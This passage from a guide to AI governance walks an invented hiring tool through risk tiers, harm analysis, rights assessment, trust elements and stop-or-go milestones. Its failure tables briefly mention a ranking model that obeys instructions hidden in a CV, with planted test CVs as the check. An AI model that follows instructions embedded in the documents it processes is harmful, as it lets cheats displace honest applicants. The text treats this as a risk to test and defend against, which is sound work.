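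If the invented employer were a US agency, its summaries would probably fall outside the high-impact tier, because they link each claim to its source and recruiters read every application. The ranking is harder to exclude because the model gives each application a position from 1 to 150 without showing points for each criterion, so a recruiter can't check how the model reached it. Under Kupor's approach, treating the ranking as high-impact is safer, at least until the team redesigns the output.

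### Adding up points

The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment assigns a system one of four levels based on answers about it. The risk questions cover six areas, and their points add up to a "raw impact score" of at most 169. The table shows the maximum for each area and invented scores for the hiring tool.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Invented hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
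| Project | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 11 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 26 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The mitigation questions cover what the department is doing about the risks, such as consulting people, checking data quality and offering a way to challenge decisions. They are worth up to 77 points. The department deducts 15% from the raw impact score only if it earns at least 80% of those points. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Level I, the lowest, covers results up to 25%, and Level II covers those above 25% and up to 50%. Level III, which the government calls "high impact", goes up to 75%, and anything higher is Level IV.

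Suppose the invented employer scores 61 of the 77 mitigation points, or 79%. It gets no deduction, and its 90 risk points are 53% of the maximum, which is Level III. With one more mitigation point, it would have just over 80% and get the deduction. Its risk score would then fall from 90 to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, which is Level II. The deduction can lower a system by one level at most. Because the level affects requirements such as the type of peer review and how much humans must be involved in decisions, a team near a threshold has a reason to look for one more point.

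Missing information can also lower the level because, under the instructions, departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since it gives no credit for a measure nobody can confirm, but for questions about risk it can make a tool look less risky than it is. If the invented team didn't yet know the answers to data questions worth 6 of its 90 points, its raw score would be 84, or just under 50%, and the tool would be at Level II even without the deduction.

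Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes into production, when they should know more. Measures they add later don't change the level until they complete a new assessment. The first result is therefore best treated as provisional and recorded with the number of unknown answers.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model used in Employment Insurance work gives a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. With no deduction, this low score put the model at Level I, which required no peer review and no notice to the people affected. The questionnaire has changed over time, and an earlier version had a maximum of 126 risk points, so anyone comparing old and new assessments should check which version each department used.

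A score is useful because it records many small judgements that an outsider can challenge one by one. But the total depends on weights that somebody chose. Data questions carry more points than questions about impacts on people, and questions about the decision itself account for only 8 of the 169 points. So a harmful use of simple, clean data could score lower than a fairly harmless use of sensitive data.

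### Where the answers differ

The next table applies the methods to three versions of the invented tool. The Canadian scores are again invented, and the US column assumes the employer is a federal agency using Kupor's approach.

| Version of the tool | EU list | US role test | Canadian score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries and ranking, with recruiters reading every application | High-risk | Probably high-impact until recruiters can check how the tool ranks | 90 points: Level III, or Level II with the deduction |
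| Summaries only | Arguable; depends on whether the summary assesses fit | Probably not high-impact | 78 points: Level II |
| Summaries and ranking, with recruiters rejecting everyone below rank 30 unread | High-risk | High-impact | 104 points: Level III, even with the deduction |

The EU answer is the same in the first and third rows because it depends on the tool's purpose, which hasn't changed. The US answer can change with the recruiters' behaviour, even if the software stays the same. The role test is therefore more sensitive to what happens to applicants, but an agency using it may be relying on a promise about future conduct.

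An employer free to design its own method could use a list to set a tool's minimum tier, then raise the tier, but never lower it, based on the output's role. The hypothetical tool would then stay in the higher tier even if recruiters promised to read everything. This method would add work on tools whose users do read everything, but the employer could reduce that work by defining a few narrow exceptions like the EU's.

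### How US agencies assign tiers

Federal agencies put a fairly small share of their AI uses in the high-impact tier. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses among the 3,611 in the 2025 inventory, or 12.3%. In 2024, when the previous administration had separate "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories, agencies flagged 351 uses, or 16.5%.

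The share of AI uses classed as high-impact varies widely between agencies. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, the Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care, reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses. That is 59% of its inventory, compared with about 7% for all other agencies combined. The Department of Health and Human Services and NASA had the two longest inventories, with 447 and 425 uses, but classed very few as high-impact. NASA told FedScoop that most of its uses were still in research, and that three potentially high-impact ones did not meet the criteria.

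NASA also accounts for part of the fall in the high-impact share since 2024, because its reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly when it began to include research and development. Without NASA, the share in 2025 would have been about 14%. The 2025 total may also leave out some ordinary uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) let agencies report some uses through a separate form but required an individual report for every high-impact one, which could make the high-impact share look larger than it is. The 2024 total is uncertain too, since Government Executive gives 1,757 uses and Brookings' percentages imply about 2,100.

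Following the same uses from one year to the next gives better evidence. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name. Of those in the higher tier in 2024, 175 stayed there and 32 moved out, including nine Justice Department uses in law enforcement. One of the 32 helps triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half the cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses moved into the higher tier, including some in health-care billing and diagnosis.

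Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter, who called the definition "extremely narrow", told FedScoop that agencies used the same reasoning for many of the 110 uses they listed as "presumed high-impact but determined not". Some agencies also removed high-impact labels around April 2026, when they had to bring high-impact uses into compliance or stop them. The deadline may have made them look more carefully at each use or given them a reason to want a lower tier.

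The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) initially put 33% of its 2024 uses in the higher tier, but reduced this to 20% after review, according to New America. It changed more classifications in July 2026, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. Customs and Border Protection moved its mobile identity tool for travellers out of the high-impact tier without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had already entered. DHS also moved out a database that officers use when screening visa applications. It said the tool was an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision, although the tool uses facial recognition to detect fraud.

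The Transportation Security Administration moved a screening tool called Answer Engine into the high-impact tier. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) kept the high-impact label on its licence-plate tool but changed the tool's status from operational to pilot and removed the tool's safeguard information. Pilots can be exempt from the minimum practices, so changing a tool's status can have much the same effect as changing its tier. ICE also retired a high-impact résumé-screening tool that it had deployed only in January.

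These figures can't show how many uses are in too low a tier, because nobody knows the correct share of high-impact uses. An agency with mostly back-office tools should have few high-impact uses, and a hospital system should have many. More uses moved down than up in Brookings' sample, but a narrower definition would produce that result even if every agency applied it correctly. The inventories are also self-reported, and their short descriptions often leave out what a person does with the output.

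They do help outsiders find specific decisions to question, such as when an agency lowers a tier without giving a reason or describes facial recognition as a search function. To measure under-classification, an independent assessor with access to the actual workflows would need to rate a random sample of uses without seeing the agencies' own answers.

### Checking the tier

Writing down the reasons for a classification takes less effort than any other safeguard. Under the AI Act, a provider that relies on an exception to the high-risk classification must record the system's intended purpose, why the use is on the high-risk list, which exception applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. It must do this before the system goes on the market, and must also register the system in an EU database. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that registration is still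 mandatory after the 2026 changes, though providers now have to supply less information. Authorities can ask for the record, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

A useful reason for a lower tier includes claims that could turn out to be false. A later reviewer learns almost nothing from "A human makes the final decision." The invented employer could instead say that recruiters open every application and cite it in their reasons. It would also promise to raise the tier if the monthly log shows that they reject more than 2% unopened. An organisation that lowers a tier should keep the earlier assessment. When DHS deleted the safeguard information, outsiders could no longer see which safeguards the agency had once thought necessary.

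Someone outside the project should also review the tier. M-25-21 requires independent review only for high-impact uses, so a use that an agency has classified lower may never get one. The chief AI officer can correct the classification but is also responsible for promoting AI adoption. In the invented employer's case, an internal auditor could read the statement of intended use and choose a tier before seeing the team's choice. If the two tiers differed, the higher one would apply until the auditor and the team agreed.

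Finally, the organisation should check a random sample of its low-tier uses, since teams rarely report when a tool has become more important than they expected. Suppose an employer has 180 low-tier uses and 18 of them belong in a higher tier. A random sample of 15 would miss all 18 about one time in five, and a sample of 30 would miss them about one time in thirty. The checker should read the logs and talk to users as well as reading the form. The logs of this employer's low-tier note-drafting assistant, for example, might show a manager pasting in CVs and asking for the best five, a hiring use that nobody has assessed.

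## Finding the possible harms and choosing which trust elements apply

The risk tier determines how much work a use needs, and the team then has to decide what to look for. For the invented employer's hiring tool, "check that it is fair" is too vague to act on. Someone has to specify who the tool might treat unfairly, what that would look like in a ranked list of applications, and who will fix it.

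One way to do this is to link seven items: affected group, possible harm, trust element, requirement, measure, evidence and owner. Suppose the affected group is job applicants returning from a career break. The possible harm is that the model treats the break as missing experience and ranks them too low, so they miss out on an interview. The trust element is fairness, and the requirement is that a career break alone does not materially change an applicant's rank. The measure is the gap in rank between two applications that differ only in the break. The evidence is a dated report of these tests on the version of the model in use. The owner, who must act on a bad result, is the employer's testing lead.

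It helps to start with the people, because a team that starts with "fairness" may choose whatever is easiest to calculate, such as the average rank of men and women, and never think of career breaks. A reviewer can also use the chain to find harms that have no measure and would therefore go unnoticed.

### Asking the people affected

People who live with the effects of a system may know about harms that its developers have never come across. In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) ran a 90-minute workshop in which 16 queer people at an AI conference examined four kinds of system, including mental health chatbots and software that removes sexually explicit images. Groups of four spent 30 minutes on a worksheet that paired each stage of development with questions such as "Whose data is included?"

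In all four cases, the groups traced harms to how someone had defined the problem and collected the data. The group that examined image removal asked who had defined "sexually explicit". If the definition reflects narrow norms, the software could remove pictures of drag performers even when it applies the definition perfectly. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this because it only measures how well the software applies the definition.

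Pranav and colleagues did not compare the workshop with a conventional audit of the same systems, so their results don't show how many harms such an audit would have missed. The participants also had technical backgrounds in AI, and the worksheet may have led the groups towards similar answers.

Some prompting is probably useful, though. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States, using 24 scenarios based on reported incidents. Participants widely recognised failures they could see in the output, such as made-up facts, but often didn't know about failures that begin earlier, such as problems in how developers collect and use data. If the invented employer only asks applicants what worries them about the tool, it will probably hear about faulty summaries. To learn more, it could show them the model's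 written instructions describing a good clerk.

Getting affected people to attend is another problem. *When no one shows up (at first)* (2025) describes a series of workshops on equity in AI. The workshop for AI practitioners drew 14 people. Turnout was unpredictable among the young people invited as an affected group, and one of their better-attended sessions had 11. Rejected applicants have even less reason to help the employer that rejected them. The invented employer should pay these applicants for their time and recruit them through organisations they trust, such as a disability charity.

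### Borrowing from safety engineering

Engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out how a machine or process could go wrong. The analyst lists every step and asks how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what effect it would have, and how someone would notice. Each failure gets three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying them gives a "risk priority number", and the team deals with the highest numbers first.

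The table shows a short analysis of the hiring tool, with invented scores.

| Step | Failure | Effect | Cause | How someone would notice | Severity × occurrence × detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the CV | Misses a qualification in an unusual layout | A qualified disabled applicant ranks too low | The software reads columns in the wrong order | Compare a sample with the originals | 7 × 4 × 7 = 196 |
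| Rank | Marks down a career break | A returning parent ranks too low | The instructions reward unbroken experience | Compare paired applications | 8 × 5 × 6 = 240 |
| Rank | Obeys instructions hidden in a CV | A cheat displaces an honest applicant | The model confuses the CV's text with its own instructions | Plant test CVs | 5 × 3 × 8 = 120 |
| Summarise | Invents a qualification | An unqualified person gets an interview | Model error | Follow the link to the source passage | 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 |
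| Decide | Recruiter rejects low-ranked applications unread | A strong applicant loses an interview | Deadline pressure | Check the log of opened applications | 8 × 6 × 3 = 144 |

The last row concerns a person's behaviour, which an analysis of the model alone would miss. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which adapts FMEA to AI, includes human and organisational causes, such as excessive trust in automated output, unclear ways to escalate a problem, and weak control over changes.

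In a case study, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA to software that generates images from text, after workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 people who developed or evaluated such systems. For the preparation of training data alone, they listed 22 possible failures, 12 of which had clear social or ethical implications. One failure that had received little public discussion was that a filter meant to remove non-English text could also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. The system would then fail to recognise vocabulary used by artists from those groups.

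The same researchers tried a second method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). In STPA, analysts identify the losses that people want to avoid, map who controls what, and consider what would happen if each instruction were missing, wrong or late. The researchers found that the team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late for anyone to use them. FMEA had missed this problem because it covered only the filtering steps. *E-LENS* (2025) applies STPA to ethics by counting loss of fairness as one of the losses. For the hiring tool, an analyst might ask what happens if the head of recruitment sees the log of unopened applications only after the vacancy has closed.

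The lead analyst in the image study needed 10 to 12 hours to apply one method to one stage. At that rate, analysing three stages of the invented employer's tool with FMEA would take about a week, plus time for interviews. Rismani and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept. The counts show how much a careful analyst can list, but they don't measure what share of later failures the list would include.

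### Past incidents and machine drafts

Searching for past incidents takes little effort and can correct for what specialists tend to overlook. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks in descriptions that developers publish with their models on the sharing site Hugging Face with 967 risks from research and industry frameworks and 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports. The table gives the share of each source that fell into each of four categories.

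| Category | Developers | Researchers | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, including fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical failure, which together made up 81% of their mentions and 51% of incidents. They were right to mention these, but they said little about people who use AI to deceive others. An employer relying on its supplier's description could easily overlook applicants who hide instructions in their CVs.

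The percentages are approximate. A language model sorted the risks into categories, and its labels matched human labels on 84% of a sample of 50. Developers copied much of their text from one description to the next, so a few authors may account for many of the mentions.

News reports also leave out harms that nobody notices. An applicant who doesn't know that software ranked them 84th can't complain to a journalist that the recruiter read only the top 30. The low figure for overreliance in the incident column is therefore weak evidence that it is rare, especially in hiring.

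The team should search for past incidents by who was harmed as well as by type of software. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), most publicly reported incidents with generative AI harmed people who had not chosen to interact with it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that 39% of incidents in the AI Incident Database harmed members of the public during activities they could not avoid, such as crossing a border. It also found that 35% harmed users and 34% harmed vulnerable people, though an incident could count in more than one group. A search for "recruitment software" would miss a benefits tool that misread CV-like documents from disabled claimants, even though the same failure could affect job applicants.

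Online discussions may contain complaints that never reach the news. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) builds a list of harms from Reddit comments. Reddit's users tend to be younger, male, American and highly educated, so the list probably under-represents harms to older people, women and people who don't speak English. The invented employer most needs to hear about groups such as older applicants and people writing in a second language.

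Language models can now draft a list of harms in minutes. In a study of one such tool, *RiskRAG* (2025), 50 developers compared its risk reports with the risk sections that already accompanied the same models, and rated the tool's reports higher on every measure. But these ratings reflect the developers' opinions, and a report can be clear, specific and well organised while leaving out the most serious harm.

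*Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared engineering documents from three language models with a human expert's. It closely examined the set whose text was most similar to the expert's and still found three recurring kinds of failure. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews AI in failure analysis and notes that language models speed up drafting and suggest new failures but estimate severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently. Today's models are considerably stronger than the ones in these studies and probably write better drafts, but they still lack facts that only the organisation has, such as how recruiters behave the day before a deadline.

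None of these studies tested all the methods on one system whose failures were already known, so we can't use them to rank the methods. Each method seems to miss different harms, which is a reason to combine them. The invented team could search for incidents, complete the failure table and talk to applicants before asking a language model what is missing. If the team saw the model's list first, it might spend its time editing that list and think of fewer harms itself.

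### Rating the harms

Risk priority numbers help a team decide which possible harms to address first, but multiplying the scores can hide important differences. In the table above, an invented qualification scores 4 × 5 × 2 = 40. Suppose another failure could reveal an applicant's health condition to their future manager, with a severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and a detection score of 2. That also comes to 40, although the invented qualification is a nuisance that a recruiter can correct and the disclosure can't be undone. The scores only rank failures on each scale. Nobody has established that an 8 is twice as bad as a 4, so it isn't clear what the product of the scores means.

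Adding or averaging scores across different rights causes a similar problem. The next table shows an assessor's ratings, from 1 (low risk) to 4 (very high risk), for the ranking tool and an invented tool that summarises staff surveys.

| Right | Ranking tool | Staff-survey tool |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | 4 | 2 |
| Data protection | 2 | 2 |
| Freedom of expression | 1 | 2 |
| Freedom of religion | 1 | 2 |
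| Fair working conditions | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 10 |
| Average | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The ranking tool looks safer by either calculation, even though it is the only one with a very high risk of discrimination. If the assessor adds three more rights that the tool barely affects, its average falls to 1.5. The more thorough assessment makes the tool look better, although nothing has improved for applicants.

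*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for researchers seeking EU funding, avoids this by assessing each right separately. Mantelero prepared the method for the European Commission's research directorate. Assessors rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, from low to very high. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, they consider how probable the harm is, how many people are exposed to it, how grave it is, and how hard it is to reverse. The method does not turn the results into numbers or average them across rights. In the example, the "very high" rating for discrimination would stay in the final result regardless of the other ratings.

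The reasoning is partly legal. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, argues that a low risk to one right cannot make up for a high risk to another, and criticises Canada's combined score for this reason. For example, a tool's good record on freedom of religion does not offset the harm to an applicant who suffers discrimination.

Using four levels also leaves no middle option. In *Entrevista Alessandro Mantelero FRIA*, an interview with the Catalan data protection authority (APDCAT), Mantelero said that people given three or five levels tend to treat the middle one as a catch-all. The Catalan version of the method has had trials in education, social benefits, hiring and biomedical research, and Croatia's data protection authority has adopted it. Mantelero considers the trials a success, but he led the group that developed the method. A better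 test would have two teams rate the same system separately and compare their answers, since assessors may disagree about whether a risk is "high" or "medium".

The note has limited authority. It is not official EU guidance, and Rijo points out that the websites it cites were last consulted between January and May 2024, so it does not cover the 2026 changes to the AI Act. The case against averaging does not depend on those changes.

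Numerical scores do help an organisation with two hundred uses sort them, since a computer can't easily sort paragraphs. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* describes a rival method, FRIAct, which calculates a score from severity and probability but keeps a separate score for each right. As a compromise, an organisation could sort uses by their highest score for any single right, without ever averaging the scores. Canada uses its total for a different purpose, to set the tier for a whole use, but a department still has to look at what makes up the total to decide which harm to tackle first.

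For the hiring tool, suppose 700 of the 9,000 applicants a year have a career gap. Discrimination against them is likely as long as the tool's instructions reward unbroken experience, and it is hard to reverse once someone else has started the job. The team therefore rates this risk very high. It then rates the risk again with the planned safeguards and must show evidence for any improvement. New instructions might make discrimination less likely, which paired tests could confirm, but missing out on a job would be just as serious. The head of recruitment signs to accept the remaining risk.

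From 2 December 2027, some deployers in the EU will have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment on an official form. The European Commission presented a draft of the form in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* on 16 November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027. The AI Office developed the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and invited deployers to try it on one of their own systems. The questions follow Article 27 of the AI Act, which covers who the system may affect, the specific risks of harm to them, human oversight, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. These deployers will have to complete the final version and send the results to the national market surveillance authority.

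To complete the form, teams still need a method for finding and rating harms. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* offers a five-phase method written mainly for public bodies. The amended Act allows teams to reuse an existing data protection assessment, but they should do so carefully. Rijo quotes Mantelero's finding that in practice such assessments pay only limited attention to other rights. The invented employer's data protection file, for example, might explain in detail how long it keeps CVs without mentioning career breaks.

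### Lists of trust elements

Once a team knows the harms, it can connect each one to a trust element from a published list. The table compares NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, the six principles in a 2021 playbook from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and the seven requirements that the European Commission's expert group published in 2019.

| Quality | NIST | HHS | EU expert group |
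|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Valid and reliable | Robust and reliable | Technical robustness and safety |
| Safety and security | Safe; secure and resilient | Safe and secure | Technical robustness and safety |
| Privacy | Privacy-enhanced | Private | Privacy and data governance |
| Fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Fair and impartial | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
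| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparent and explainable | Transparency |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Responsible and accountable | Accountability |
| Human oversight | No separate entry | No separate entry | Human agency and oversight |
| Society and environment | No separate entry | No separate entry | Societal and environmental well-being |

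The lists largely agree, so a team doesn't need to spend weeks choosing between them. The main differences are in the last two rows. One of the hiring tool's worst failures is a recruiter rejecting applications without reading them, and only the EU list has an element that directly covers this problem. NIST deals with human oversight elsewhere in its framework, so a team that copied only the seven characteristics could miss it.

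The Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023), a guide for the UK's Department for Business and Trade, has its own list of principles: sustainability, safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and data stewardship. It also warns that no such list can account for everything. If a harm fits none of the elements, the team should keep it in the assessment and add an element that covers it.

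### Tailoring the list

The Turing Institute's guide and a blueprint from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) tailor these lists in different ways. The blueprint, *Towards Trusted AI* by Wirth, Maftei and colleagues, starts with about 160 questions from UNESCO's ethical impact assessment and assigns them to five phases, from system design to the system's effects on people. A team screens the questions for its use case and doesn't have to answer them all. It then picks indicators from a catalogue, such as how quickly staff detect and resolve an incident.

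The Turing Institute's process starts with far fewer items, and the team must consider all of them during scoping. The team evaluates each of the six principles against what it knows about the system and documents the result, so a later reader can see that it considered even the principles it judged to matter little. This leaves a better record of the choice than the DFKI method, which gives more detailed help with measurement. A team could use the Turing process to decide which elements apply, then the DFKI catalogue to find indicators for them.

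One objection to tailoring is that a team can drop trust elements it finds inconvenient. A supplier that can't explain its rankings would prefer that the customer decide explainability doesn't apply, and the customer's project manager, with a launch date to meet, may too.

Making every team answer every question would not solve this. Rao and colleagues found 64,116 model descriptions with a section on risk, but in 52,983 of them the developers had left the default template in place. These developers were mostly describing models with no regulator checking their work, so staff completing a compulsory assessment might try harder. Still, a standard heading seems to do little to make people think about risk. Someone who has to answer 160 questions, most of them irrelevant, will probably copy the answers from the last project.

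A fixed minimum is a better safeguard. An organisation can decide that certain elements always apply above a given tier, including legally protected ones such as privacy and equal treatment. This stops teams from removing those elements, but a team could still keep "fairness" on its list and measure something unrelated to the likely harm. The minimum should therefore also cover harms, so that every harm rated high or very high has a requirement and a measure, and no team can exclude an element needed to address one of them.

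The organisation should also require a written reason for each trust element a team excludes, as it does for a lower tier. The team should explain why none of the listed harms depends on that element and what would change its mind.

Someone outside the project can then review those reasons, but a review can fail if its scope is too narrow. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines 22 official documents about a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to screen reports of child neglect. The county commissioned an external ethical review and evaluations of the tool's process and impact. The affected families appear in the documents only as people whose data the tool processes, never as participants. The county's 2024 evaluation measured accuracy and racial disparities but did not examine whether treating poverty as a sign of risk was itself harmful. The study concludes that objections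 to the tool's premise were filtered out before participation began.

The documents can't show everything that officials heard in meetings, but the case does show that all three safeguards make it harder to remove an element from the list and do little about a harm that nobody put there. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, proposes funding for public participation in rights assessments and ways for people to challenge the results. Those measures would give outsiders a chance to add harms to the list, and would work best early on. The invented employer, for example, should ask applicants whether it ought to rank them at all while it can still easily drop the ranking.

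The objection is good when a team can choose trust elements privately, but much weaker when the team must first find the harms, with help from affected people, and then defend each exclusion to someone who can overrule it. This review could still fail if the reviewer depends on the team for information or wants the project to succeed.

### The choice for the invented tool

The hypothetical team links the most serious possible harms to six trust elements. This section leaves out the pass marks because the team sets them along with its milestones.

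| Affected people and harm | Element | Requirement | Measure | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with career gaps rank too low | Fairness | A career break alone makes no material difference to rank | Rank gap between paired applications | Test report for each model version | Testing lead |
| Disabled applicants with unusual CV layouts lose a qualification | Reliability | Summaries include every required qualification in the CV | Share of qualifications missed, by layout | Sample checked against originals | Testing lead |
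| Low-ranked applicants face rejection unread | Human oversight | A recruiter opens every application before deciding | Unopened rejections, by rank | Monthly log | Head of recruitment |
| Applicants with a wrong rank cannot get it corrected | Transparency | Recruiters can trace a rank to the published criteria; applicants know how to request another reading | Planted ranking errors that recruiters find; requests answered | Exercise results; request log | Recruitment manager |
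| Honest applicants lose out to hidden instructions | Security | Hidden text does not change a rank | Rank change in planted CVs | Security test record | IT security lead |
| Recruiters or the supplier see equality-monitoring answers | Privacy | The answers stay separate from the hiring process | Accounts with access; attempts to open the file | Access log | HR data manager |

Accountability has no row of its own because every row already names an owner.

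The team's first draft left out transparency because the supplier's model didn't show how it reached a rank. The internal auditor rejected this because a recruiter who can't see why an applicant ranked 84th can't correct a mistake, a harm already on the list. The team must now either get points for each criterion, with links to the passages that support them, or launch the tool without the ranking.

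The auditor did accept the exclusion of environmental impact. The team assumed that the model would use 5 watt-hours per application, or 45 kilowatt-hours a year for 9,000 applications, roughly one British household's weekly electricity use. None of the serious harms depended on this element. The team included the calculation in its written reason and committed to reconsider the exclusion if the supplier's own figure is more than ten times higher or other employers adopt the tool.

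Trust elements can also conflict. The Turing Institute notes that explainability often conflicts with confidentiality or safety. Wirth and colleagues found a conflict between fairness and performance in their pilot, an image generator trained on students' artwork. Removing the lower-graded pieces would improve the images, but it would also exclude some students' work and make the model less representative. The blueprint leaves it to the people involved to agree on a balance, and lets the students vote on who does the grading.

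In the hiring tool, fairness conflicts with privacy. Paired tests can show the effect of changing one detail, but they can't show whether real applicants from a particular ethnic group rank lower because they describe their experience differently. To find that out, someone has to link the rankings to applicants' equality-monitoring answers. The employer promised to keep those answers away from recruiters, and applicants who stop believing the promise may stop answering.

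The employer settles the conflict by giving the task to an equality analyst outside the recruitment team. After a vacancy closes, the analyst matches the answers to the ranks, reports only totals for groups of at least 20 people, and deletes the matched file within 30 days. The supplier receives none of this information. The data protection officer checks that the arrangement is lawful and consistent with what applicants were told, and the head of recruitment signs the decision.

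Unfair treatment of small groups takes longer to detect. A group that makes up 2% of applicants would have about 3 people among the 150 applicants for one vacancy, which is too few to report. Over three months, with 15 vacancies and 2,250 applicants, it would have about 45. The analyst can then compare their ranks as percentages of each list's length, because a rank of 30 means something different in a longer list. But if the tool treats the group unfairly, the employer may not find out for three months, and by then other people will have started those jobs. The team records this risk next to the decision and runs extra paired tests for the smallest groups before the tool goes live.

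## Setting milestones that can stop a project

The hypothetical hiring team now has a requirement, a measure and an owner for each serious harm. But the tool could still go live after failing every test, because nobody has agreed which result would stop the launch. Setting a trust milestone means agreeing on that before the results are in.

Many projects hold review meetings that cannot stop the project. For example, the supplier demonstrates the tool, someone raises a worry about career gaps, and the team promises in the minutes to "keep fairness under review". The pilot then starts as planned. To tell whether such a meeting was a milestone, a reader needs to see what the team wrote down beforehand.

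### The milestone record

One page is usually enough. The table shows the invented team's record for the decision to let recruiters see live rankings.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | May four recruiters use the summaries and rankings on five live vacancies, with about 750 applications? |
| Evidence | Paired tests, results on past applications, a security test and a three-month silent evaluation, all on the same version of the model |
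| Exit criterion: paired tests | Over 300 pairs, a career break costs an applicant fewer than 3 places in 150 on average, even at the upper end of the 95% interval |
| Exit criterion: past applications | With at least 1,600 people in each group, the ratio of selection rates is at least 0.80, even at the lower end of the 95% interval |
| Exit criterion: security | Hidden instructions improve the rank of none of 300 planted CVs |
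| Date fixed | 2 March, a week before the silent evaluation began |
| Who decides | The head of recruitment, who accepts the remaining risk, and the internal auditor, who can refuse |
| Possible outcomes | Continue, continue with conditions, rework or stop |
| How long approval lasts | Three months from the first live vacancy, or until the supplier changes the model if that happens sooner |

The question covers only the next step because asking whether the tool is trustworthy would lead to a long discussion. Restricting that step to four recruiters and five vacancies also limits the harm a wrong answer could do. The evidence has to come from one version of the model. A supplier can replace the model between the paired tests and the silent evaluation, in which case the team would be approving a combination that nobody had tested.

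*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for AI in heart medicine, has a longer list of things that a hospital's oversight body should approve before deployment, including prohibited uses, the data the tool depends on, the route for reporting incidents and the procedure for major updates. The invented employer's statement of intended use already covers some of these, so the milestone record can refer to it. The framework also advises hospitals to keep their own record of the deployed version, even when the vendor supplies documentation. An employer that relied on the supplier's version history might later be unable to show what it had approved.

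"Continue with conditions" is the outcome that needs the most care, because the project moves on while something remains unfinished. It suits cases where the delay can't hurt anyone, such as when the user guide still needs to be made clearer. If hidden instructions still change the ranking, the right outcome is "rework", which means the tool returns to an earlier phase and must meet the same criterion again. "Stop" means that someone switches the tool off and cancels the spending.

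A team can decide in advance which results lead to which outcome. *AEGIS*, a scheme for medical AI systems that change after release, sets a minimum safe performance and compares each new version with a fixed reference. In a trial with sepsis prediction, a version that performed worse than the reference went to clinicians for review, while a difference between sites led to conditional approval. Rules like these prevent people from negotiating the outcome after they see the result. But thresholds cover only the harms that someone chose to measure, so a person must still be able to stop a tool that meets every threshold.

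### The question at each phase

The table gives one question for each phase and an invented result that ought to stop or change the hiring project.

| At the end of | Question | A result that should stop or change the project |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Is this a problem that AI should help with? | Most of the delay comes from arranging interviews |
| Design and data | Can the team lawfully get the data it needs, including data to test for each serious harm? | The employer has deleted the past applications it needs to study career gaps |
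| Development | Does the tool do the task on past cases, for every affected group? | Summaries lose qualifications from two-column CVs |
| Testing | Does it do as well on live cases while nobody relies on it? | A new application form scrambles the summaries |
| Pilot | Do people use it as the statement describes, and does it beat the old process? | Reading time falls because recruiters stop opening low-ranked applications |
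| Deployment | Can the organisation supervise it for all users? | Nobody has time to read the monthly log |
| Operation | Is the last approval still valid? | The supplier has replaced the model |
| Retirement | Can the organisation switch it off and still answer for past decisions? | Deleting the tool would delete the reasons for last month's rejections |

A project is easiest to stop at its early milestones. At the end of the concept phase, the hypothetical employer has spent only a few days timing old vacancies. By the end of the pilot, it has signed a contract and trained recruiters, and a manager has told the board about the project.

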